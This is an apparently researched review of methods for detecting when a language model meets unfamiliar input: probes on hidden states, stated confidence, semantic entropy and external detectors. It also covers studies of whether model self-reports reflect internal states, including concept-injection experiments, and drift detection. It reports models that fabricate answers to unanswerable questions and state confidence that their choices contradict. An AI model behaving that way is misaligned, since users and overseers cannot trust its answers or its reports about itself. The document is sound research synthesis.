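A bank that runs an open model could ask the model what it recognises, train a probe on its hidden states, or put an external detector in front of it. Scores from separate experiments can't show which method works best, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs are much easier to tell apart in some datasets than in others. A fair comparison gives every method the same inputs and labels. Few studies do this for unfamiliar inputs. Brzezinka compared semantic entropy with internal measures on famous and invented athletes, and the internal measures did better. Most other comparisons on shared inputs test a related property, such as whether an answer is wrong.

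### A detector with its own memory

The most direct comparison comes from *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026), which describes a chatbot with a separate memory. When a user explains a new concept, the system stores the explanation with an embedding of the concept. For each later question, an encoder outside the chatbot embeds the question and finds the most similar item in memory. The novelty score rises as the similarity falls. The system instructs the chatbot to answer from the stored fact if the score is below 0.35, to hedge if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and to say that the concept is new and ask for an explanation if it is above 0.65.

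For each test, Mouchon drew 15 concepts from a mixed pool of people, places, technical items and invented terms and taught them to the system, leaving another 15 untaught. Mouchon then tested how well three methods separated the taught concepts from the untaught ones, averaging the results over eight draws. The external detector had an AUROC of 0.966. The chatbot's stated confidence that it knew the answer, from 0 to 100, scored 0.618, and only 0.51 when its replies included some randomness. The probability it gave to "yes, I know" as against "no" scored 0.292, well below chance.

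The comparison favours the detector, because "known" meant stored in the detector's own memory, which it could easily check. The chatbot had to answer a different question. If a draw left a real city untaught, the chatbot could truthfully claim to know it and still lose points. Mouchon attributes the chatbot's 0.292 to its claiming to know invented concepts as confidently as real ones. But equal confidence would give about 0.5, so the chatbot must have been more confident about the untaught concepts than the taught ones, perhaps because some of the untaught ones were real and well known. Reversing the score would give 0.708, but as with the distance scores for toxic messages, a user would have to know in advance to reverse it.

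The test is also small, with only 225 pairs of concepts per draw. All eight draws come from the same pool, so the confidence interval of ±0.024 doesn't cover other kinds of concept. In a separate test with pictures of unknown objects, both the chatbot alone and the full system declined to name any of them. The detector is still useful for a company whose chatbot should answer only from the company's documents, because in that case the list in memory defines what counts as familiar.

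### Probes and the model's own words

Two studies report that probes find information models fail to express. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large, and had the model continue. The numbers themselves are familiar, so this tests whether a model registers an error in its context, not whether it recognises unfamiliar input.

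Probes separated corrupted from clean conversations with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. Of six measures of output uncertainty, such as next-token entropy, the best scored 0.57 to 0.69. None of the four variants without extended reasoning hedged in any of its 258 responses. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave the highest or lowest value, and were wrong equally often with either.

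The probes may have had an easy task. A probe that used only the average of the token embeddings, taken before the model had done any processing, scored about 0.91. That average depends only on which tokens the prompt contains, so the planted numbers and units must often have been odd in themselves. Goel and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, not whether an earlier step was wrong, which may partly explain why the models did not report the errors.

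The probes could not predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. This result is less certain than the first, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, which left few correct answers for an error to change.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation or comparison, and whether they change something in the world, as a booking does. Probes on four models, trained on 1,600 labelled requests, got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 new ones, depending on the model. When asked to classify the requests in words after seeing four examples, the same models got 54% to 69% right.

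The label for whether a question needs outside information is the closest to unfamiliarity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe predicted this label correctly 97.3% of the time, and the model's self-report was correct 78.8% of the time. But "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information even though every model's training data includes text about Ronaldo. The labels are also the same for all four models, so they cannot reflect what any one of them has learned.

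Training probably accounts for much of the gap between the probes and the models' self-reports. Classifiers that learned from the same 1,600 examples, but saw only the text of the requests, also beat the self-reports, getting all three labels right 83% to 86% of the time. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was larger on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number asked for. On those requests, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%.

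### When the answer already contains the information

A probe has to beat more than the model's words, because the probabilities behind those words may carry the same information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested this with logic problems. Qwen3 models had to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so the property is logical validity, not unfamiliarity. A model chooses between the two answers by the sign of the margin between their logits:

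$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

The smallest model answered YES to all 1,200 problems, although half had invalid conclusions. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, and the margin did so with an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for every problem.

| Qwen3 model | Correct answers | AUROC, margin | AUROC, probe |
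|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

Raising the margin required for a YES from 0 to about 2.9 increased the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81% on kinds of problem not used to choose that threshold. Showing it four worked examples had nearly the same effect. The largest model's lower accuracy had another cause, since 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. In the two larger models, the probe added almost nothing to the margin.

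Villuri and colleagues found that a probe also has little to offer when the model never worked out the answer or when the mistake is visible in the text. When the smallest model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54. With only two or three moves the probe did help, scoring 0.70 against the margin's 0.59. When the models wrote their own conclusions, bad ones were often fragments. Ten simple features, such as length and completeness, scored at least 0.95 on the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, while probes scored at most 0.84.

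Choo and colleagues compared their probes with the labels that models wrote, not with the probabilities of those labels, so a better threshold on those probabilities might narrow the gap between the two methods. A better threshold would not help in Mouchon's test, because the chatbot's yes-or-no probabilities ranked the concepts the wrong way round, and moving a threshold does not change the AUROC.

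### Three methods on 842 questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared how well verbalised confidence, probes and agreement among ten sampled answers predict whether a model's answer is correct. Qwen2.5 models correctly answered 28% of the 842 questions, which covered facts and mathematics.

They measured calibration and also *resolution*, which is how well a method sorts right answers from wrong ones. They divided the answers into groups by confidence. If group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ answers and a share $\bar y_k$ of them is correct, and $\bar y$ is the share correct overall, then

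$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2$$

A method that gave every answer a confidence of 28%, the average accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated but have a resolution of zero. A method that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have a resolution of $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, which is 0.202 here. Verbalised confidence reached 16% of that maximum after the researchers rescaled it, the probe reached 25% and agreement among samples reached 31%. Verbalised confidence was the best calibrated of the three because it stayed close to the average accuracy.

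Before adjustment, models' stated confidence scores were nearly useless. Across the study, 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or higher. The same models passed on 27% of those questions when a correct answer earned 1 point, a mistake lost 2, and a pass scored 0. Under these rules, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure would never pass.

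Probes did better when Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) gave three models ready-made right and wrong answers to judge in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. A simple probe on the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.64 for verbalised confidence, 0.66 for the probability that the model gave to an answer being true, and 0.53 for perplexity. Finding the best layers and training the probes took about 35 seconds for 5,000 labelled examples. However, when the main direction that separated the ready-made answers was applied to answers that Qwen2.5 7B had written, the AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.94 for the original probe. A bank would therefore need to label its own chatbot's answers before relying on such a probe.

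Whether probes or repeated sampling work better also depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used questions that invite common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence. Semantic entropy, which is computed from repeated samples, scored 0.58, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92.

### When all the output-based methods fail

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them when asked again and whether it gives their words a high probability. Methods that measure agreement between repeated answers miss the repeated mistakes, and methods that use token probabilities miss the high-probability ones. Only a second model acting as a judge can catch mistakes that are both, and only if it has the relevant knowledge.

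Chauhan applied 15 scoring methods of these three kinds to answers from Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, the best method of each kind separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80. On 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, the best methods scored only 0.48 to 0.59. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 methods scored below 0.5, the level expected by chance. The models fabricated answers to about nine in ten of the SelfAware questions.

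Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot and argues that all three kinds of method must fail when a model invents the same confident answer every time and the judge has the same knowledge gap. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. All 500 questions were unanswerable, so the AUROC measures how well a method separated the few acceptable responses (36 for Llama) from the fabrications, not whether it could tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Many SelfAware questions are also about familiar subjects.

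PopQA's questions about rare entities, those with at most 100 Wikipedia page views a month, are a better guide to unfamiliar input. For 38% to 50% of these questions, the models gave varied, low-probability answers, which all three kinds of method can detect. For another 13% to 31%, the models confidently repeated the same answer. For example, a model may answer "politician" every time it is asked for an obscure person's occupation.

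Chauhan also trained a probe on Llama's final layer, using right and wrong answers to trivia questions. On SelfAware it scored 0.44 with the model's weights compressed and 0.43 without compression, so compression is unlikely to explain the low score. A probe on layer 8 scored 0.63, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73 after correction for testing four layers. The model therefore seems to contain some information about these failures, but 36 acceptable responses are too few to establish how much.

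### A yes-or-no question without an answer

Sampling and judging both require the model to write an answer first. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) propose Internal Confidence, a method that needs neither an answer nor any training. The prompt asks the model whether it can answer a question accurately and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No". Ji and colleagues had found that Llama 2 nearly always says yes when asked this directly, but the probability of "Yes" can still vary between questions.

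Chen and colleagues calculate that probability from the hidden state at every layer $\ell$ and every token $n$ of the prompt, by applying the model's final output step early, and take a weighted average:

$$\text{IC} = \sum_n \sum_\ell w_{n,\ell}\, P(\text{Yes} \mid h_{n,\ell})$$

The weights fall quickly with distance from the last layer and the last token. Under the published formula, the second-last layer has about 37% of the last layer's weight and the third-last has about 2%, so the method mostly uses the end of the network.

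The labels record whether the model's answer was right, so this too is a test of error. The average AUROC across two sets of factual questions and one of school mathematics was 0.60 for a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5 14B. For Phi, this was no better than the ordinary probability of "Yes" at the last layer.

The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On the mathematics questions, it took 0.3 seconds per question with Qwen and scored 0.668, while semantic entropy took 152 seconds and scored 0.600. The best of the eight methods that need a written answer used the probability of that answer, scoring 0.685 in 25 seconds.

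### Access, cost and results

The rows below come from several studies, so only scores on the same test are comparable. Scores are AUROCs unless shown as percentages.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | Ordinary use of the chatbot | One short reply | 0.62 on taught and untaught concepts; 0.64 on ready-made answers |
| Probability of "yes" or "true" | Output probabilities | One pass over the prompt | 0.29 on taught and untaught concepts; 0.66 on ready-made answers; 0.89 to 0.98 on logic |
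| Internal Confidence | Hidden states and output weights | One pass, 0.3 seconds | 0.67 on errors in mathematics |
| Semantic entropy | Ordinary use, plus a model to group the answers | Several full answers, 152 seconds | 0.60 on errors in mathematics; 0.58 on misconceptions |
| Probe | Hidden states and labelled examples | One pass, after training | 0.77 to 0.92 on misconceptions; 0.95 on ready-made answers; 0.96 to 0.99 on logic |
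| Text-only classifier | The question and labelled examples | Very little | 83% to 86% on the needs of a request, against 93% to 95% for probes |
| External detector | A reference set, but no access to the chatbot | One embedding and a search | 0.97 on taught and untaught concepts |

The best methods in each comparison had information the others lacked. Probes had labelled examples, and Mouchon's detector had the list of taught concepts. A user who has neither can use only the first four methods, which did much worse except on the logic problems.

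### How many flags are right?

Even a very high AUROC can go with mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags are right, or about 16%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar,

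$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi \times \text{catch rate}}{\pi \times \text{catch rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-flag rate}}$$

In a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, like Mouchon's, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its AUROC would be about 0.99 in both cases if the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

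When 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the detector could wrongly flag just under 1% of familiar inputs and still have half of its flags be right. A test with 15 familiar concepts can't establish a rate that low, because a single false flag would make the rate 6.7%.

Some researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve instead, which does fall when the targets are rare. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) used it to score how well detectors find exactly where a fabrication begins in a text. On text Mistral had written, a detector using Mistral's own hidden states scored 0.221, and one using the hidden states of a smaller outside model scored 0.242. With simpler detectors, Mistral's own states did slightly better.

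Requiring two detectors to agree would help if they made different mistakes. Two independent detectors as good as the one above would agree in flagging about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 25 of the familiar ones, so 78% of the inputs flagged by both would be unfamiliar. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. On the SelfAware questions, Chauhan found no weighting of the output-based methods that raised the AUROC above 0.61.

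Whether 16% is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. Chen and colleagues used Internal Confidence to decide when a small model should consult search results, and found thresholds that reduced the number of searches without lowering accuracy. At 16%, five out of six flags would be false alarms. These would waste some time and money if each flag started a search, but they would turn away people with ordinary questions if each flag made the chatbot refuse.

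## Do self-reports draw on internal states or on surface cues?

A chatbot's reply that it has no record of a country called Norlandia may depend on a familiarity signal in its hidden states. Alternatively, training may have taught it to give that reply to names that look made up, in which case anyone who read the question could have given the same warning. The difference matters when a name is misleading, because a model that relies on how a name looks would accept an invented "Dr Helena Marwick" and flag a real person with an odd name.

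### The outsider test

You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to infer it from what you do or say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain *privileged access*, people's special relation to their own mental states. A language model *introspects*, in this sense, if its report depends on internal states that an outside observer cannot see. This suggests testing whether the model predicts its own state better than an outsider who has the same text.

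Some apparent successes fail this test. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as accurately.

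Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add the stricter condition that the report must come from a representation *of* the internal state, not just from the state itself. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state was unusually large could detect tampering that no outsider could see, but they would not count it as self-monitoring. Such a rule would satisfy a user who only wants warnings about unfamiliar names, so privileged access matters more here than the stricter condition.

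### Reports about grammar and fame

An earlier study by Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts did. The other models may have done worse because they had different training data and tendencies. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared each model with others nearly identical to it.

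They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one grammatical and the other not. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

A model's reported preference, ΔMeta, comes from asking it which of two sentences is better English and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. If model A introspects, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches model B's, even when the two models differ only in their random training seed.

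Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They compared the preferences each model reported when asked which sentence was grammatical with its direct preferences, measured from the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence by either method, so they understood the question. But on the 294 sentence pairs that produced some disagreement between models, the correlation between reported and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's reports matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but its own probabilities had no extra advantage. After adjustment for similarity, the match between a model's reports and its own probabilities was slightly worse than expected.

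A second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no right answer could make all the models agree. The result was the same. The closest comparison used only the OLMo models, because only they came in versions with different random starts. With correlations this low, a small advantage would be hard to detect. The study was about preferences between sentences, so it does not directly answer the question about names.

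*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports the nearest test on names. Models from three companies saw two names at a time and chose the one they recognised better, and the researchers combined these choices into a ranking for each model. A model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a panel of models knew the names. Among names the model demonstrably knew, its ranking had a correlation of about 0 with its own record. The three companies' rankings agreed with one another at about 0.90, so a model from another company could have given almost the same answers.

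The figure of 0 may be too low, because leaving out the names a model doesn't know narrows the range and lowers the correlation. The models also almost never chose an invented name over one they knew. That makes the reports useful, but an outsider who had heard of the real person would make the same choice. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models' descriptions of their own behaviour, and notes that training does not select for accurate ones.

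### When the text gives the answer away

Ji-An and colleagues tried to test introspection with labels taken from a model's own hidden states. The model read short statements such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The researchers used a probe to measure the hidden state for each statement along one direction, then sorted the readings into two groups. They showed the model some statements with their group labels and had it predict the labels of new ones. The model did much better than chance, apparently by reading its own activity.

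Singh and colleagues point out that the probe had learned to separate ethical violations from acceptable behaviour. The model could have worked out from the examples that one label meant bad behaviour. To remove this clue, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still defined a direction in the hidden states, but one without an obvious meaning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label, and the 70B version's result was similar.

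This failure is weak evidence against introspection, since even a person with excellent self-knowledge could not report the activity of an arbitrary set of brain cells. But it removes the evidence for introspection that the original success seemed to provide. In another version of the task, classifiers given only the input embeddings predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs. The prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France, and the model had to predict, on a three-grade scale, how strongly its hidden states favoured each answer. Across two models and two measures, 42% to 54% of the predictions were correct. Classifiers that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% to 57%. The scores are not directly comparable,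 because the classifiers had up to 450 training examples and the models only 30, but they show that the names alone contain enough information to reach that accuracy. The researchers suspect that the classifiers used how common the names are, which is also an obvious clue to whether the names appeared in a model's training data.

### Games that reward knowing one's limits

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by adapting a method from research on animals, which can't give them. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The aim is for the team to answer as many questions correctly as possible. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

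The games used 447 science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Ackerman first recorded which questions each model got right without a teammate. A link between those results and the later choices is not enough, because some questions look easy to everybody. Ackerman therefore calculated a *partial correlation*, which removes what surface features can predict. With one such feature $z$, it is

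$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

where $x$ is whether the model was right before and $y$ is whether it now chooses to answer. Suppose these correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.5 with how easy the question looks. The partial correlation is then (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.2, so half of the original link remains.

Ackerman controlled for topic, type of answer, human difficulty ratings where available, question length and the share of non-letter characters. Many of the 17 models still had a significant partial correlation, but the highest was only 0.3. Another measure used the entropy of a model's original answer, which reflects its uncertainty whether or not the answer was right. On this measure, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

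The models made poor use of whatever information they had. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Several models passed questions with numerical answers to their teammate more often, although they were better than average at them.

A simpler mechanism could produce some of these results. If the model has to output either an answer or a word for "delegate", it may choose "delegate" whenever no answer has a high probability. Ackerman ran a version in which the model chose only between "answer" and "delegate", without giving the answer, and models could still succeed.

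In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing what it was, and has to give a different one. To do this reliably, it needs to anticipate what it would have said. Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. When GPT-4o changed its answer to a multiple-choice factual question, it picked its original second choice 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three remaining options, according to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games.

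These results are better evidence of introspection than a confident self-description, but neither game included another model for comparison. A different model might predict GPT-4o's errors from the questions alone, as Mistral's hidden states predicted Llama 2's errors. The interim report also suggests that models may treat unfamiliar names in the factual questions as a sign that they don't know the answer. Ackerman's controls for length and topic would not remove that clue. If a model judged a name by its spelling, the analysis could count this as use of an internal signal.

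Even a real internal signal may not be a signal of knowledge. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Afterwards the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. On questions far from the training topics, however, the trained estimates followed the *consistency* of the model's answers more closely than their accuracy. For a question with $M$ options, consistency is

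$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. A model that gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01. An estimate based on consistency would draw on the model's own state and still be badly wrong, as semantic entropy can be.

### Noticing a planted disturbance

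Researchers can change a model's hidden states without changing the text, so an outsider who sees only the text cannot detect the change. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this with Claude models in 2025. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the hidden states, and asked whether the model detected anything. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting.

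In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They counted only coherent responses because strong injections often produce nonsense.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, by layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, by layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
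| Reported one when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

With so few control trials, the true rate of false reports could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. But the difference from the best layers is too large to be due to chance.

The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words, whatever the injected concept, which suggests that the models detected something unusual without identifying it. Correct guesses may not have come from detecting the concept either, because injecting a vector for "oceans" makes a model more likely to write about oceans. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.

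An injection might also just make a model answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with ordinary questions whose answer is plainly no, but more with questions worded like the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injections in itself more often than that, so some of the effect remains after these controls.

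The models' remaining ability to detect tampering may be a general sensitivity to unusual hidden states. In most of these experiments, the hidden states are unusual on exactly the trials in which someone has tampered with them, so the results can't show which of the two the models detect. Singh and colleagues added a condition without tampering, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called this an injection. When they could also choose "manipulation by text", they still failed to distinguish it from injection. Llama favoured "injection" and Qwen favoured "nothing".

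In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the AI safety organisation LawZero used disturbances that carry no meaning and so cannot suggest a word. *Dropout* sets a random share of the numbers in a model's activations to zero and scales up the rest. *Gaussian noise* adds a small random amount to each number. The researchers disturbed the activations for one of two sentences in a prompt and asked the model which sentence it was. All four models they studied, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, were about 80% accurate or better when the disturbance was strong enough, and the two Qwen3 models reached 100%. Someone who saw only the text would be right 50% of the time.

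To check that the models weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question, the researchers asked which sentence was about a given topic, such as animals. Each model had a range of disturbances that it could locate while still answering more than 95% of these questions correctly.

Naming the kind of disturbance was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed any sign of being able to do it. From the weakest disturbance to the strongest, its accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.2% for dropout and from 4.3% to 15.5% for noise. Its average over the two kinds rose only from about 50% to 57% because it nearly always answered "dropout". With the labels "masking" and "jitter", it had no such bias and identified strong noise 89.6% of the time. Unrelated labels such as "rotation" and "permutation" did not produce the same pattern. With nine labelled pairs of examples in the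 prompt, its average accuracy passed 70%, and it learned less well when the labels were swapped. This is some evidence that Qwen3-32B connected the disturbance with the right word, but it was only one of four models.

Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detect injected concepts best when they act as the assistant that post-training created. They conclude that post-training largely brings out this ability. Barez and colleagues judge from the wider research that models can have privileged access to their own internal states for some tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

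### From a planted disturbance to an unfamiliar name

The injection experiments pass the outsider test because nothing in the text reveals the injection. An unfamiliar name does appear in the text, so any reader can use its spelling and context to guess that it is unfamiliar. A model could be excellent at noticing injections and still judge names from those cues.

Strong injections also push hidden states outside their usual range, often far enough to garble the output, whereas new names are routine for a language model and produce a modest signal. In Che and Li's tests on Gemma, only unnaturally large values of the unknown-entity feature raised refusals much. A model might report an injected change and miss the change a new name produces.

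Users would welcome a model that could report any irregularity, even though Singh and colleagues treat such general detection as a reason to doubt introspection. The model would have to respond to unfamiliar input, however, and the evidence on whether odd text triggers these reports is mixed. The prompts about an obsession triggered them in two models. But when Lederman and Mahowald put an out-of-place word such as "Bread." into the model's own earlier reply, without an injection, neither of their models reported an injection. A simple next step would be to put an invented name into the same prompt, inject nothing, and see whether false reports increase.

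Some evidence supports a shared mechanism for anomaly detection and self-reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained a model to report low-level signals in its own processing. The parts of the model that detect anomalies were also responsible for these reports. The paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access without such training.

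Brzezinka's steering of Gemma-4-12B is closer to the task, because it changed whether the model declined to answer while the names in the questions stayed the same. But the internal state behind those refusals may itself depend on spelling, which was a partial clue to whether a name was real. An odd-looking name may affect the hidden states and lead to a refusal regardless of whether the model saw that name in training.

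### An experiment that would decide it

Testing two models on the same names, with each name in only one model's training data, would rule out spelling as an explanation. Elbadry and colleagues gave identical questions to models with different training cutoffs, but those models differed in many other ways, and the scores came from probes rather than from what the models said.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that a much cleaner comparison is feasible. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, replacing some of the text with documents from 7,814 matched pairs. A coin flip decided which document from each pair to include. The developers' released version of the model was trained on the same data apart from these replacements. The researchers measured the probability that the models assigned to the documents,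 not what the models said about them.

The same design would work for self-reports. An experimenter could invent 2,000 people, write short biographies of them and use coin flips to divide them into groups A and B. Model 1 trains on the biographies in group A and model 2 on those in group B, with everything else the same, including the later chat training. Both models then say whether they recognise each name. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of names that they claim to recognise, the effect of training is

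$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(R_1 - R_2)_{A} + (R_2 - R_1)_{B}\bigr]$$

Suppose model 1 claims to recognise 40% of group A and 10% of group B, and model 2 claims 15% and 45%. The models differ by 25 percentage points on group A and 35 on group B, so $D$ is the average, 30 points. The effect of odd-looking names cancels out because each name counts once for each model, and any general tendency of one model to say yes also cancels out. If the reports depended only on appearance, $D$ would be close to zero, because the groups were assigned by coin flip and an outsider could not tell them apart from the names.

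The number of times each biography appears would need to vary, perhaps from one to a hundred. Banaei and colleagues found that a single exposure raises a document's probability on average but rarely makes it possible to tell whether a particular document was seen. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, compared how two models with different training data predicted the same sentences, and found a rank correlation of about −0.08 between a sentence's exposure and how hard it was to predict. If a model stores almost nothing after one reading, its failure to report that reading is weak evidence about its capacity for introspection. Chat training should not be an obstacle, since 89% of the average effect in OLMo 2 remained after it.

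A probe on the same names would help to interpret the result. If the probe distinguished the names a model had trained on from the others but the model's reports did not, the model would have information that it doesn't use in its reports. If both did, the experimenter could erase the probe's direction and see whether $D$ falls. A fall would be good evidence that the reports had depended on the familiarity signal, at least in a model small enough to train twice.

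## Does flagging keep pace when input drifts away gradually?

Most experiments on recognition compare clearly familiar inputs with clearly unfamiliar ones, such as the names of famous and invented athletes. In practice, input can also change gradually. A bank's customers may adopt new slang over several months, and a long conversation can move from a well-known subject to an obscure one without any single message standing out.

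Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe several ways in which a stream of data can change. In *abrupt* drift, new data replace the old all at once. In *gradual* drift, in their narrow sense, old and new data both arrive for a while, in changing proportions. In *incremental* drift, the data change smoothly. A detector that scores one message at a time can handle changing proportions, because the hundredth sonnet sent to a bank is as unlike a mortgage question as the first. Smooth change is harder to detect because every message looks much like the ones just before it.

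### Fixed and moving references

Whether a detector catches gradual drift depends on what it compares the input with. Suppose the input starts at the reference and moves 0.5 standard deviations per step in the same direction, and an alarm sounds when the measured distance exceeds 3 standard deviations. A detector that keeps its original reference set will sound the alarm at the seventh step. A detector that replaces its reference set at every step with the previous step's inputs will never sound it, because the distance it measures is always 0.5.

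| Step | Distance from a fixed reference | Distance from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 (alarm) | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 (alarm) | 0.5 |

The detector with the fixed reference flags the input at the seventh step. The detector with the moving reference never flags it, however far the input drifts, because each comparison covers only one step. Both detectors would have flagged a sudden jump of 3.5 standard deviations.

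*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses both designs on data from online shops. The moving version compares a block of recent records with the block just before it, and the fixed version compares every block with data from before the drift. Small blocks suit sudden drift but may miss gradual change, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026).

A longer window can trigger the alarm in the example, unless the detector also recalculates the standard deviation from that window. A reference that averages the previous 12 steps lags 6.5 steps behind, so the distance is 3.25 and the alarm sounds. If the detector recalculates the standard deviation from those 12 steps, the drift within them roughly doubles the standard deviation, and the distance falls to about 1.6. No window length would then bring the distance above 1.75.

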